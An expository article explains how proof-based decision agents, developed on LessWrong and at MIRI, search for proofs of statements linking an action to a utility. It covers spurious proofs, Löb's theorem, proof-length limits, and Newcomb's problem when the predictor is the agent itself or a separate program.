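# How proof-based decision agents check promises of the form "if I output a, then utility is u"

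## Agents, world programs and the sentence to be proved

A proof-based decision agent is a computer program that chooses an action by searching for mathematical proofs about the consequences of its possible actions. Writers on the forum LessWrong and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed the idea mostly between 2009 and 2015. They wanted an exact version of decision theory, the study of what it means to choose well. The usual method in decision theory is to work out what would happen after each available action and take the one with the best result. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue that the problem lies in the words "would happen". A deterministic program in a deterministic environment takes exactly one action, so any account of what would happen after a different action describes the program doing something it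 does not do. Proof-based agents replace "what would happen" with a sentence of arithmetic, which either has a proof in a given system or does not.

### Two programs without inputs

The agent program, A(), takes no input and returns one action from a finite list. The world program, U(), takes no input either. It contains A(), or depends on it in some less direct way, and it returns a number, the utility, which measures how good the outcome is. Benja Fallenstein's post *From halting oracles to modal logic* has about the smallest example possible, here with the actions numbered 1 and 2:

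```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10
    else:
        return 5
```

The problem is to write A() so that U() returns as high a number as possible. A() has to do this for many different world programs that its programmer has not seen. Vladimir Slepnev set the problem up in this form in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), where the agent has the source code of both A() and U(). Nothing is random or hidden, so the agent lacks only the results of calculations it has not yet done.

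In an ordinary control problem, the outcome is a function of some variable that the controller sets. Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) stresses that U() has no such variable. U() does call A(), but replacing each call with A()'s own code leaves nothing that could take a second value. U() is therefore a constant, a program that computes one fixed number.

Nesov answers the worry that nothing is left for the agent to control by arguing that a number can be fixed even if the agent cannot work it out. The agent normally cannot infer whether a sentence such as "A()=1" is true, but what it returns determines whether the sentence is true, and so also settles whatever follows from it. On this view, the agent has to use the definitions of the two programs to work out how the utility depends on its action, and nobody has to give it a description of that dependence.

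### From mathematical intuition to proof search

The idea of treating a decision as the output of a computation, with consequences wherever that output matters, comes from Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post that led to what is now called updateless decision theory. Dai asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code and a string of bits containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must choose an output string. To choose, it has to consider the consequences of returning Y instead of Z.

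Some consequences of the algorithm returning Y instead of Z are easy to trace. Any program that calls the algorithm as a subroutine receives Y instead of Z, and someone who knows that program can follow the difference through the rest of its run. Dai called these the computational consequences. The wider class of logical consequences also includes effects on programs that never call the algorithm. Such a program might call a different subroutine that always returns the same output as the algorithm, or always returns the first bit of that output, so its run depends on the choice just as firmly. The physical universe counts as another program, or at least another mathematical object, that contains the algorithm.

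For each possible output, Dai's algorithm forms a probability distribution over the ways the programs it cares about might run. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility. The post does not explain where the probabilities come from, though finding them is nearly all the difficulty of deciding. Dai called uncertainty about mathematics an open problem and assumed, for the time being, a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies beliefs about the likely consequences of each choice.

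Proof search was the first specific method anyone used in place of the intuition module in Dai's theory. Slepnev's 2010 algorithm looks for proofs of sentences that link an action to a utility, and returns the action with the highest utility it has found. Slepnev credited Nesov's notion of "ambient control", which built on Dai's theory. Dai's theory built on Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. A LessWrong wiki entry describes Nesov's ambient decision theory as a variant of Dai's theory that replaces the intuition module with first-order logic.

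An intuition module could rate a consequence as likely, but the proof search that replaces it either produces a proof or produces nothing. Soares and Fallenstein observe that a proof-based agent can identify the best choice only where some proof connects that choice to a good outcome, which makes random environments awkward for it. The advantage of proof search is that every step the agent relies on can be inspected.

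### Proofs, and programs as arithmetic

A formal system S consists of axioms and rules of inference. A proof in S is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* requires that a mechanical procedure can recognise the axioms and the correct uses of the rules, so a mechanical procedure can also check proofs.

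Most of this literature uses the formal system Peano arithmetic (PA). It has a few axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction: if a property holds of 0, and holds of n+1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. Induction is infinitely many axioms, one for each property the language can express, but a program can easily check whether a given sentence is one of them.

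S is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so an agent using one could find a proof of any utility. S is *sound* if it proves only true sentences, which here means true of the programs concerned. A sound system is always consistent, but a consistent system can be unsound. For example, if PA is consistent, adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" produces a system that is unsound but still consistent. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system with enough arithmetic does not prove its own consistency, so PA cannot refute the new axiom. An agent reasoning in the enlarged system could be wrong without ever reaching a contradiction.

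Arithmetic is about whole numbers, so statements about programs have to be coded as statements about numbers. Kurt Gödel assigned numbers to formulas and proofs so that the text can be mechanically converted to the number and back. The same method works for the run of a program, since a finished run is a finite list of machine states. "A()=1" then abbreviates "some number codes a complete run of A() that ends with the output 1". Whether a particular number codes such a run can be checked mechanically, and PA proves the right answer for each number.

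If A() is an ordinary program that halts and returns 1, PA proves "A()=1" by tracing the run. PA also proves "A()=2" false, because a deterministic program has only one output. The tracing proof is little help to the agent itself, because if A() searches all proofs up to some length, a proof that retraces the whole search is far longer than any proof the search reaches.

All of this presupposes *source code access*, meaning that S has the definition of A() among its axioms. The alternative is an *action symbol*, a name for the agent's output with no axiom about how the output is produced. A consistent S can then have axioms that limit the output to 1 or 2 and fully specify how U() uses it, and still prove neither "A()=1" nor its negation.

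Arithmetic can also express provability. "S proves P" becomes "some number codes a proof in S of the sentence P", written □P. Sentences about what a proof-searching agent does can therefore be written in the same language as the proofs it searches through. This also holds for an idealised agent with a provability oracle, a device that always answers correctly whether S proves a given sentence. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) uses such a device. Such an agent has no ordinary run to trace, but a formula containing □ still describes what it returns.

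### What an implication promises

The agent tries to prove a sentence of the form "A()=a implies U()=u", which means that if the output is a, the utility is u. Such a sentence is called a promise here. The word "implies" stands for material implication, which is fully defined by a truth table.

| A()=1 | U()=10 | A()=1 implies U()=10 |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
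| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. It requires no causal link between the parts. Suppose that in Fallenstein's example the agent returns 1 and the utility is 10. Then "A()=2 implies U()=5" is true, which seems right, but so are "A()=2 implies U()=0" and "A()=2 implies U()=1000000". As *Embedded Agency* (2019) puts it, false propositions imply everything, so every promise about an action the agent does not take is true, regardless of the utility in the promise.

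For the action that the agent takes, only the first two rows of the table apply, and the promise is true exactly when the utility is u. If S is sound and the agent returns 1 after finding a proof of "A()=1 implies U()=10", then the utility is 10, because the implication is true and the agent's action makes its first part true.

Nesov calls a sentence that justifies an action in this way a "moral argument". His example joins two promises, one for each of two actions, and he notes that one of them must be true simply because its "if" part is false.

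So an agent can choose badly even when the promises it relies on are true. A comment under Slepnev's 2010 post gives the example of a world that pays 1000 if the agent returns 1 and 5 otherwise. The agent relies on a module that assigns probabilities to sentences, and the module gives 99% to both "A()=1 implies U()=1" and "A()=2 implies U()=5". The agent therefore returns 2 and gets 5. Both sentences are true, yet the agent gets 995 less than it would have by returning 1. A reply in the same thread concluded that the distinction between truth and provability may be central to decision theory.

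The distinction matters because a promise can be true without having a proof. "A()=2 implies U()=1000000" is true if the agent returns 1, but proving it for that reason requires first proving that the agent does not return 2. For a program that returns 1 unconditionally, this takes a line or two, and PA then proves every promise about action 2, including absurd ones. For a program whose output depends on a long search, it is much less clear whether PA can prove this. A proof that relies on the agent not returning 2 is a *spurious proof*, which is valid but useless as a guide to what the action brings about.

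### How a program mentions itself

Fallenstein's agent for the little world is about as short as the world is:

```
def A():
    if Provable("A()=1 implies U()=10"):
        return 1
    if Provable("A()=2 implies U()=10"):
        return 2
    return 2
```

The code of A() contains quoted sentences about A() itself. With source code access, "A()" in the quotation must include the full definition of A(). That definition contains the quotation, which must include the definition again, so the text seems to be infinitely long.

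A quine gets round this. The name usually refers to a program that prints its own source code, and the device also works in English:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out exactly that instruction. It contains a copy of only one half of itself, along with directions for rebuilding the whole from that half. A program can rebuild its own text in the same way and then use the text however it needs to, such as by placing it in a sentence and checking whether S proves that sentence. Soares and Fallenstein concede that this may seem circular and cite a theorem of Hartley Rogers that guarantees it works. The program obtains its text this way but not its output, which it may have no quicker way to find than by running.

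The same construction works for sentences of arithmetic. For any property F that the language can express, the diagonalization lemma supplies a sentence D such that S proves "D if and only if F holds of the code number of D". People often read D as asserting that it has property F itself. According to the encyclopedia's entry on Gödel, this reading calls for caution, since the lemma shows only that the two sides have the same truth value, not that they mean the same thing.

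### Löb's theorem

One theorem about provability comes up again and again with these agents. Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about sentences equivalent to their own provability, and Martin Löb's answer went well beyond the question. In words: if S proves "if P is provable in S, then P", then S proves P. In symbols:

> If S ⊢ □P → P, then S ⊢ P.

Here "S ⊢" means "S proves", and S can be PA or any similar system that includes it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, PA proves surprisingly little about its own reliability. Everything PA proves about the numbers is true, so "if PA proves P, then P" holds for every P. But PA proves this conditional only in the trivial case where it already proves P.

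A discussion under *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* applies Löb's theorem to the sentence "2+2=5". PA refutes 2+2=5, so within PA the sentence "2+2=5 is not provable" is equivalent to "if 2+2=5 is provable, then 2+2=5". If PA proved the first sentence, it would also prove the second, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 2+2=5. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that 2+2=5 is unprovable, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

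The proof uses the self-reference just described and three facts about □: if S proves P, then S proves □P; S proves that □(P → Q) and □P together imply □Q; and S proves □P → □□P. Assume that S proves □P → P.

1. The diagonalization lemma gives a sentence B such that S proves B ↔ (□B → P).
2. Hence S proves □B → □(□B → P), and from that □B → (□□B → □P).
3. S also proves □B → □□B, so it proves □B → □P.
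4. With the assumption, S proves □B → P.
5. But □B → P is equivalent to B, so S proves B, and therefore □B, and therefore P.

Patrick LaVictoire wrote the MIRI introduction to explain why so many of the institute's papers cite Löb's theorem (1955). His short answer, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) quotes, is that the theorem illustrates the basic self-reference involved when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. An agent that acts on proofs can easily meet the theorem's condition. Suppose A()'s code would make it respond to a proof of P with an action that makes P true. Then □P → P holds, and if S can derive this from the code, then by the theorem S proves P, whether or not P is a sensible thing for the agent to act on.

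### Four things "checking a promise" can mean

Whether an agent can check a promise without its source code may depend on which of four tasks is meant.

**Recognising the form.** A promise is a string of symbols with an action from the list on the left and a utility on the right. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm builds these strings from a template, going through the outcomes from best to worst and trying every available action with each. A few lines of code can build or recognise such strings, and the task seems to require nothing about the agent beyond a name for its output.

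**Verifying a given proof.** Someone supplies the proof, and the checker goes through it line by line. The philosopher Peter Suber notes in *Gödel's Proof* that an effective test for being a proof exists whenever the formulas, axioms and rules can be recognised mechanically. The checker can therefore be simple, and it doesn't need to trust the supplier. A line that cites an axiom passes only if the axiom is on the checker's list, so it matters whether the proof ever cites the definition of A(). One comment under Slepnev's post suggests that most proofs of promises, perhaps all, need only the places where the world program calls the agent. How far that holds depends on the world program.

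Suber warns against confusing a test for proofs with a test for theorems. Systems of this strength usually have no test for whether a sentence is a theorem. An agent that searches through proofs in order of length will find one if it exists and otherwise search forever, so it needs either a limit on the search or an oracle. Soares and Fallenstein accept the oracle because they use the algorithm to define the best choice and don't intend anyone to run it. Another comment under Slepnev's post proposes a "listener" that reads proofs from sources such as game theory books instead of searching for them. If an agent does search, what must its axioms include about A() for a proof to exist, and how long is the shortest proof?

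If S is sound, a verified proof establishes that a promise is true. But a promise about an action the agent does not take is true whatever utility it names, because its "if" part is false. To act well on a promise, the agent therefore also needs its promises about the rejected actions to be informative. Whether they are may depend on how A() searches for proofs and what it does with the ones it finds. It also depends on the soundness of S, which S cannot prove. The programmer, who can reason about the agent from outside S, may therefore have to establish some of this instead.

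## Newcomb's problem when the world program calls the agent by name

The example in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* is a version of Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The person knows all of this before choosing.

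| | Forecast: opaque box only | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Two standard rules of choice give different answers here. The principle of dominance favours an option that does better in every state of the world. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever the forecast was, so dominance recommends both. But the choice is also strong evidence about the forecast. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the opaque box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000. An expected utility calculation that uses probabilities conditional on the choice therefore recommends the opaque box alone.

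According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal decision theorists follow the principle of dominance and favor taking both boxes, because a choice cannot cause an earlier forecast. They accept that people who take one box end up richer, but reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Some favor taking both boxes even if the forecast is certain to be accurate, since a person who took one box would still have done better by taking both.

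### The world program

Slepnev's version has no money and no person, only a program that returns a number. He named the two programs world() and agent(). With the names U() and A(), and with 1 for taking the opaque box and 2 for taking both, it reads:

```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if A() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if A() == 2 else 0)
```

The call to A() in the box2 line is the forecast, and the call in the return line is the choice. Both calls run the same deterministic program, so they return the same value, and only two of the four entries in the table are possible, 1,000,000 and 1,000. For U() to return 1,001,000, A() would have to return 1 in the box2 line and 2 in the return line.

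The dominance argument compares two entries in the same column, but the program can reach only one entry in each column. A causal decision theorist could fairly object that the way the program is built settles the matter. But Slepnev's problem was to write an A() that makes U() return as much as possible, and U() returns 999,000 more when A() returns 1 than when it returns 2.

### The algorithm

A() cannot find out what to do by running U(), because U() would run A(), which would run U() again, and so on forever. Slepnev's algorithm reads the two programs and proves things about them instead:

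```
def A():
    promises = []
    for text in all texts of length at most N:
        if text is a proof in S of "A()=a implies U()=u":
            add (a, u) to promises
    return the a that goes with the largest u in promises
```

N is a length limit that the programmer writes into the code. Only finitely many texts fit within it, so the program always halts. One reader of the post worried about an endless regress when a world contains two copies of the agent. Slepnev answered that the agent lists proofs about itself and never calls itself. The search might also find no promise, and Slepnev suggested that the agent could then return a random action or zero.

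### Two derivations

The search succeeds in this world because both of the promises it needs have short proofs. This is the one for action 1:

| Line | Sentence | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A()=1 | assumption |
| 2 | 1≠2 | arithmetic |
| 3 | A()≠2 | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | box2=1,000,000 | line 3, the box2 line of U() |
| 5 | U()=box2+0 | line 3, the return line of U() |
| 6 | U()=1,000,000 | lines 4 and 5, arithmetic |
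| 7 | A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000 | lines 1 to 6, dropping the assumption |

The proof for action 2 is a line shorter:

| Line | Sentence | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A()=2 | assumption |
| 2 | box1=1,000 | the box1 line of U() |
| 3 | box2=0 | line 1, the box2 line of U() |
| 4 | U()=box2+box1 | line 1, the return line of U() |
| 5 | U()=1,000 | lines 2 to 4, arithmetic |
| 6 | A()=2 implies U()=1,000 | lines 1 to 5, dropping the assumption |

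The right-hand columns contain the three lines of U(), some arithmetic and some logic, but not the definition of A(). The proofs assume that "A()" stands for the same number wherever it occurs. This holds for every deterministic program without inputs and doesn't depend on how A() works.

Slepnev thought this was typical of promises, whose proofs mostly "don't actually need to look at the implementation of the agent", only at the calls in the world program. He made the same observation about the Newcomb program in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. A reader there asked whether this observation could help separate serious promises from silly ones, and guessed that a proof from the world's code alone might be enough to make a promise serious, though not required.

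The "enough" half of that guess looks right for this program. Since neither proof mentions A()'s code, both proofs also work for any other program in A()'s place. If that program always returns 2, then "A()=2 implies U()=1,000" is not vacuous, because its "if" part is true. So the promise gives the correct payoff in this world for a program that takes both boxes, even when the agent that proves it takes only one.

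### How the chosen promise comes true

Suppose that N is large enough for both proofs and that the search finds no other promises. The list then holds (1, 1,000,000) and (2, 1,000), and A() returns 1. By the first promise, U()=1,000,000.

Slepnev called the reason this works "very weird." Most of the promises the agent proves have false premises, since A() returns only one value. The exception is the promise with the largest utility, which is self-fulfilling in the sense that the agent goes on to make its premise true. The agent's output makes only the premise true, since the connection between returning 1 and getting the million was already in the code of U().

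The promise about action 2 is only vacuously true. Nesov points out in *Controlling Constant Programs* that the outcome this promise describes is inconsistent, since U() returns 1,000,000. The agent can still use the promise as a description of a possible world, because it has no short proof that the world is impossible.

A commenter on Slepnev's post pointed out that this argument covers only the action the agent takes. Suppose the search finds "A()=1 implies U()=5" and "A()=2 implies U()=1,000". The argument shows that the agent will return 2 and get 1,000, but not that it would have got 5 by returning 1. The commenter doubted that this second claim has any clear meaning beyond the fact that the search found the promise. To trust the comparison, one also needs a reason to think that the search doesn't find bad promises about the action the agent rejects.

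### One utility for each action

Another commenter gave such a reason, arguing that the agent can prove only the two promises derived above. Let x be the action that A() returns and y the other action, and assume that S is consistent.

1. The agent returned x, so the largest utility it proved for x is at least as large as the largest it proved for y.
2. If S proved two different utilities for x, it would follow that A()≠x. But A() does return x, which S can prove by tracing the run, so S would be inconsistent.
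3. If S proved two different utilities for y, it would follow that A()≠y. From this S could prove "A()=y implies U()=u" for any u whatever, including a u larger than anything it proved for x. The agent would then have returned y.
4. So each action has exactly one provable utility, 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2. The larger belongs to action 1, so x is 1.

In step 3, choosing the largest utility protects the agent. If the agent could derive a contradiction from the premise that it takes some action, it could also prove that the action yields arbitrarily high utility. It would then take the action, so the contradiction would follow from a true premise. Slepnev argues that an agent able to derive a contradiction from one of its premises would "imagine" unlimited utility, return the corresponding action, and so prove the Peano axioms inconsistent "or something".

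But the argument cannot be quite right as it stands, because step 3 fails if "S proves" allows proofs of any length. S does prove A()≠2 by tracing the agent's whole run, and from that it proves every promise about action 2. So "S proves" has to mean "S proves within the limit N", which rules out those long proofs. Suppose the proper proof for action 2 has length g and a proof of some rival promise about action 2 has length s. Combining them into a proof of an absurdly high utility takes roughly g+s, plus a little for the extra steps. If that total is more than N, the agent never finds the absurd promise, and step 3 doesn't exclude the rival. A rival promise whose proof uses nearly the whole limit could therefore get onto the list.

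In Newcomb's problem this would not change the agent's action. Let u be the largest utility on the finished list and a its action. The agent returns a, so S proves A()=a by tracing the run, and with the promise it proves U()=u. S also proves the actual value of U(), so if S is consistent, that value is u. The list contains (1, 1,000,000), so u is at least 1,000,000, and U() returns that much only if A() returns 1. The agent therefore returns 1, regardless of what else is on the list.

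The same reasoning works in any world. If S is consistent, an agent that finishes its search and picks the action with the largest promised utility gets at least as much as every promise it found. The limit must be long enough for the search to reach the good promise. The agent must also finish the search, because if it stops once it has one promise for each action, it might stop on a bad one.

Slepnev confirmed this reading in the comments on *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012). A reader had worked out that a search with a large enough limit will find the intended proofs as well as any spurious ones. Slepnev agreed, added that the intended proofs "kill" the spurious ones, and said that this had been the idea of the 2010 post.

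*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) proves a related result for agents with a provability oracle. For each action, such an agent tries the possible utilities in a fixed order and keeps the first one for which S proves the promise. If the order starts from the highest possible utility, the agent takes the best action. This holds for the same reason as in step 3. If S proved that the agent does not take some action, the agent would assign that action the highest possible utility, and would then take an action for which S had proved a false promise. The paper also shows that, for this class of agents, no other order guarantees the best action in every world.

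### How long is long enough?

The weak point of the 2010 algorithm is its limit N on proof length. A proof has to state what it proves, so with source code access it will probably be longer than the code of U(), which includes the code of A(). The programmer doesn't know in advance which worlds the agent will face, so they cannot know how large N must be.

If the limit N is too small, the agent can choose the worse action. The proof for action 2 above is one line shorter than the proof for action 1. If N allowed only the shorter proof, the agent would find only "A()=2 implies U()=1,000", take both boxes and get 1,000. The promise would be true, and the agent would have followed its algorithm. Slepnev later called the limit "a magic constant in the code" that nobody can derive from the world program alone.

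### Why the agent cannot finish the argument itself

The reasoning in the last few paragraphs, which shows that A() returns 1, is fairly short and uses only source code that the agent has. If the agent could follow it, it would prove A()=1, then A()≠2, and therefore "A()=2 implies U()=1,000,000,000". The commenter who raised this problem later found why the agent can't. After the agent finds its two promises, it can conclude that there are no others only by assuming that S is consistent, which S cannot prove.

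Another comment in the same discussion gives an example in which the agent can cooperate or defect. The agent has proved that cooperating brings 5 and defecting brings 2, so it will cooperate, but it cannot prove that it will. If its formal system were inconsistent, there might also be a proof within the limit that defecting brings 42, and then the agent would defect. Slepnev writes that proving its own choice in this way would amount to the agent "assuming the consistency of its own proof checker".

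This blocks one route to a proof of A()=1. Will Sawin, commenting on *Controlling Constant Programs*, gave an argument that blocks all of them, except near the length limit. Suppose the agent finds a proof of A()=1 that is short enough to leave room for a few more lines. Those lines can turn it into a proof of "A()=2 implies U()=1,000,000,000", which the agent adds to its list. The agent then returns the action with the largest listed utility, which is at least a billion, but U() never returns that much. So if S is consistent, it has no proof of A()=1 that short. Someone outside the agent, with a stronger formal system or more time, can still prove what the agent will do.

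The limit matters here too, because a formal system can prove some finite claims about its own consistency. A comment on *A model of UDT without proof limits* cites a result that for each number n, ZF (the standard axioms of set theory) proves that no ZF proof of length n or less reaches a contradiction, and the length of this proof grows only polynomially with n. So a proof that the agent's list is complete may well exist, and may be much shorter than a trace of the whole search, but by Sawin's argument it must still be too long for the agent to find and use.

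A commenter on Slepnev's post tried to give the agent the missing knowledge as an axiom of utility maximisation, but Nesov showed that the axiom leads to a contradiction. Under the axiom, if "A()=a implies U()=u" and "A()=b implies U()=v" both hold, and u is greater than v, then A()≠b. With the two Newcomb promises, this gives A()≠2, and since the output is 1 or 2, A()=1, which looks like the right answer. But "A()=2 implies U()=1,000,000,000" also follows from A()≠2. Applying the axiom to this and "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000" gives A()≠1, which contradicts A()=1.

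The rule does not describe the program correctly. It covers all true implications, including every implication about an action the agent doesn't take, which is true because its premise is false. The real A() responds only to implications it has proved within the limit. Nesov concluded that the rule leading from arguments to actions should stay outside the theory in which the agent looks for arguments. The programmer can use the rule to check that the agent is doing well. The agent should not know its decision while it works out what depends on that decision.

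### Replacing the calls with a constant

The world program is only three lines long, and several readers proposed a much simpler method. The agent replaces every call to A() in the world program with a constant, runs the result, and repeats this for each action. It then returns the constant that gave the highest utility. For Newcomb's problem this takes two runs. The program returns 1,000,000 with 1 in place of A() and 1,000 with 2, so the agent returns 1.

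The runs follow the proofs almost line by line. Substituting 1 for A() serves the same purpose as the assumption "A()=1", and the later steps compute box2 and the total as lines 4 to 6 of the proof do. But each run takes only a few operations, while the proof search has to go through every text up to the limit. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 texts of length 100, and a real proof in S would be far longer than 100 symbols. One commenter doubted that the algorithm could run even on Slepnev's toy example.

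When asked what his algorithm added for worlds where the calls are easy to find, Slepnev replied, "Admittedly, not much." He said he wrote the post to show that an agent can know itself perfectly and still consider what it might do instead, and he called the whole thing completely impractical. The one advantage he mentioned is that proof search can also detect a call to another program that provably returns the same value as the agent. Nesov gave much the same answer when a reader called Drahflow raised the objection under his own post.

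Benson-Tilsen accepts the objection for "behavioral" worlds, where any two agents that return the same action get the same utility. In such a world, one could just as well ask what happens when another program with a known output replaces the agent. The reason to study promises about A() itself is to understand agents that can, for example, recognise copies of themselves by deduction.

Neither method guarantees much outside behavioral worlds. If U() reads the agent's source code or measures how long the agent takes, it can single out any agent and punish it. Slepnev concluded that no agent can do well in every world of that kind, and admitted that his post hadn't made the restriction to behavioral worlds clear enough.

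Even in Newcomb's problem, the method of constants requires the programmer to decide which calls to replace. If the programmer replaces both calls, the method favours taking only the opaque box. If the programmer treats the call in the box2 line as part of the surroundings and replaces only the call in the return line, the constant 2 adds 1,000 to whatever box2 contains, so the method favours taking both boxes. This is the dominance argument again, expressed as a choice about which code to edit. The proofs of the two promises don't require this choice, because "A()" is the same term in both lines and an assumption about its value applies to both.

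## A predictor written as a different program

In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov also gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which the forecast and the choice are calls to different programs. His world2() computes the forecast with another program, agent2(), which returns the same output as the agent but doesn't have to resemble it in any other way. With U2() for world2() and A2() for agent2(), it reads:

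```
def U2():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if A2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if A() == 2 else 0)
```

The earlier proofs can no longer be completed. "A()=1" and the return line still imply that U2()=box2+0, but box2 depends on A2(), and nothing in the code of U2() connects A2() with A(). That code implies only that the utility is 0 or 1,000,000 if the agent returns 1, and 1,000 or 1,001,000 if it returns 2. All four entries of the payoff table are possible again, and neither result is a promise, because a promise specifies a single utility.

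The missing piece is a lemma, "A()=A2()". With it, the proof for action 2 goes through:

| Line | Sentence | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A()=A2() | the lemma |
| 2 | A()=2 | assumption |
| 3 | A2()=2 | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | box2=0 | line 3, the box2 line of U2() |
| 5 | U2()=box2+1,000 | line 2, the box1 and return lines of U2() |
| 6 | U2()=1,000 | lines 4 and 5, arithmetic |
| 7 | A()=2 implies U2()=1,000 | lines 1 to 6, dropping the assumption |

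The proof for action 1 uses the lemma in the same way and shows that the utility is 1,000,000. An agent that runs the 2010 algorithm with a large enough limit then returns 1, as before.

### Proving that the two programs agree

A sound system S cannot prove the lemma from the definition of only one of the programs. Suppose S proved it from the definition of A(), with no axiom about A2(). The same proof would work for any program in A2()'s place, including one that returns whichever action A() doesn't return, and the lemma is false for that program. The same argument with the programs swapped rules out a proof from A2()'s definition alone. S therefore needs both definitions, unless the problem statement supplies the lemma as an axiom.

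The agent needs to prove that the two programs return the same output without proving what that output is. It can't use a proof that consists of running both programs and comparing the results, because that would include a proof of what A() returns. By Sawin's argument, S has no proof of that short enough for the agent to find and extend.

Such a proof exists for the simple pair of programs below. Search() stands for the agent's entire bounded search through proofs, which ends in a recommended action.

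```
def A():
    if Search() == 2:
        return 2
    return 1

def A2():
    if Search() != 2:
        return 1
    return 2
```

| Line | Sentence | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search()=2 or Search()≠2 | logic |
| 2 | If Search()=2, then A()=2 and A2()=2 | both definitions |
| 3 | If Search()≠2, then A()=1 and A2()=1 | both definitions |
| 4 | A()=A2() | lines 1 to 3 |

The proof uses only the few outer lines of each program and the fact that Search() finishes and returns the same value in both places. The agent needs its own source code to find this proof, but it doesn't have to predict what its search will return.

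Proving other pairs equal takes some arithmetic. In the comments on a 2012 LessWrong post, *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, a reader imagined one program that returns f()+g() and another that returns g()+f(), where both subroutines are too slow to run. Comparing the texts shows only that they differ, but a theorem prover that knows addition is commutative can prove the outputs equal in one line. The post's author had hoped to reduce every such proof to running code and comparing code, and replied by deriving commutativity from a recursive definition of addition. But the author conceded that the method would then have to work on arbitrary pieces of code, not just those that occur in U().

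Nesov's statement of the problem stipulates that agent2() has the same output as agent(). If S takes "A()=A2()" as an axiom, the proofs of the promises don't need the definition of A() or A2(), and even a checker without access to the agent's code can verify them. But the proofs are reliable only if the axiom is true. Suppose A2() always returns 2, and the agent has the false axiom but not A2()'s code. It proves the same two promises, returns 1 and gets 0. Taking both boxes would have given it 1,000.

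### Dependence that the agent has to infer

Nesov used world2() to argue that the agent should work out for itself how the outcome depends on its action. The only call to A() in U2() is in the return line, and replacing just that call with constants leads back to the dominance argument for taking both boxes. Searching for the agent's code instead of its name also misses A2(), because its code is different.

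His third world, world3(), makes the mistake even easier by giving the agent's action as a parameter:

```
def U3(action):
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if A2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if action == 2 else 0)
```

U3 takes the action computed by A() as its parameter. The problem is the same as before, but the parameter draws attention to one of two equally important connections. U3(2) is exactly 1,000 more than U3(1). If the agent returns 1, then A2() also returns 1, and U3(2) is 1,001,000. But S proves that if A()=2, then U3(A()) is 1,000.

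These numbers don't conflict. The first, 1,001,000, is what U3 returns when its input is a 2 that the agent didn't produce. The second is what follows from the agent producing a 2. A causal decision theorist would use the first number to choose, while Nesov uses the second. An agent whose forecast always matches its action never receives 1,001,000.

Nesov's remedy is to pass A() as the parameter, so that the world becomes U3(A()), a program without inputs. Once the code of U3 replaces the call to it, this program is equivalent to U2(). In the comments, Nesov suggested that another equivalent program, agent3(), could also replace the agent in the return line. The world would then contain no calls to A() that someone could replace with constants, but the agent could still prove its promises with a second lemma, "A()=A3()".

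Nesov calls this *ambient control*. The agent controls its environment "potentially from anywhere", through any part of it whose behaviour follows from statements about the agent's decision. The idea goes back to discussions of timeless decision theory, where Yudkowsky suggested that a decision could control the world through more points than the agent's actual location. Nesov said that a problem statement should list neither the connections between the decision and the world nor the possible worlds in which the agent acts differently. The problem needs to define utility only for the actual world, and the agent's proofs supply descriptions of the others.

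*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* uses the same point to separate causal decision theory (CDT) from ambient and updateless decision theory (ADT and UDT). The post divides an agent into a "Simulator" that runs code for a limited number of steps, a "Correlator" that looks for proofs that two programs return the same value, and an "Executive" that divides resources between them. A causal agent is one without the Correlator. When a subroutine takes too long to run, the agent treats the subroutine's output as unknown. In U2(), it might give A2()=1 some probability p. It then expects 1,000,000p from taking one box and 1,000,000p+1,000 from taking both, so it takes both.

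The author added in the comments that if the world program calls the agent's own function twice, even the causal agent takes one box, because it directly influences both calls. On this account, Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem doesn't distinguish between the theories, but Nesov's does.

### An opponent with the same code

The Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical program has the same structure. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without communicating. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use these payoffs for the agent:

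| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

The opponent's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped. The world program looks up the payoff for the pair A(), A2(), where A2() is now a second program with a different name and identical code to A().

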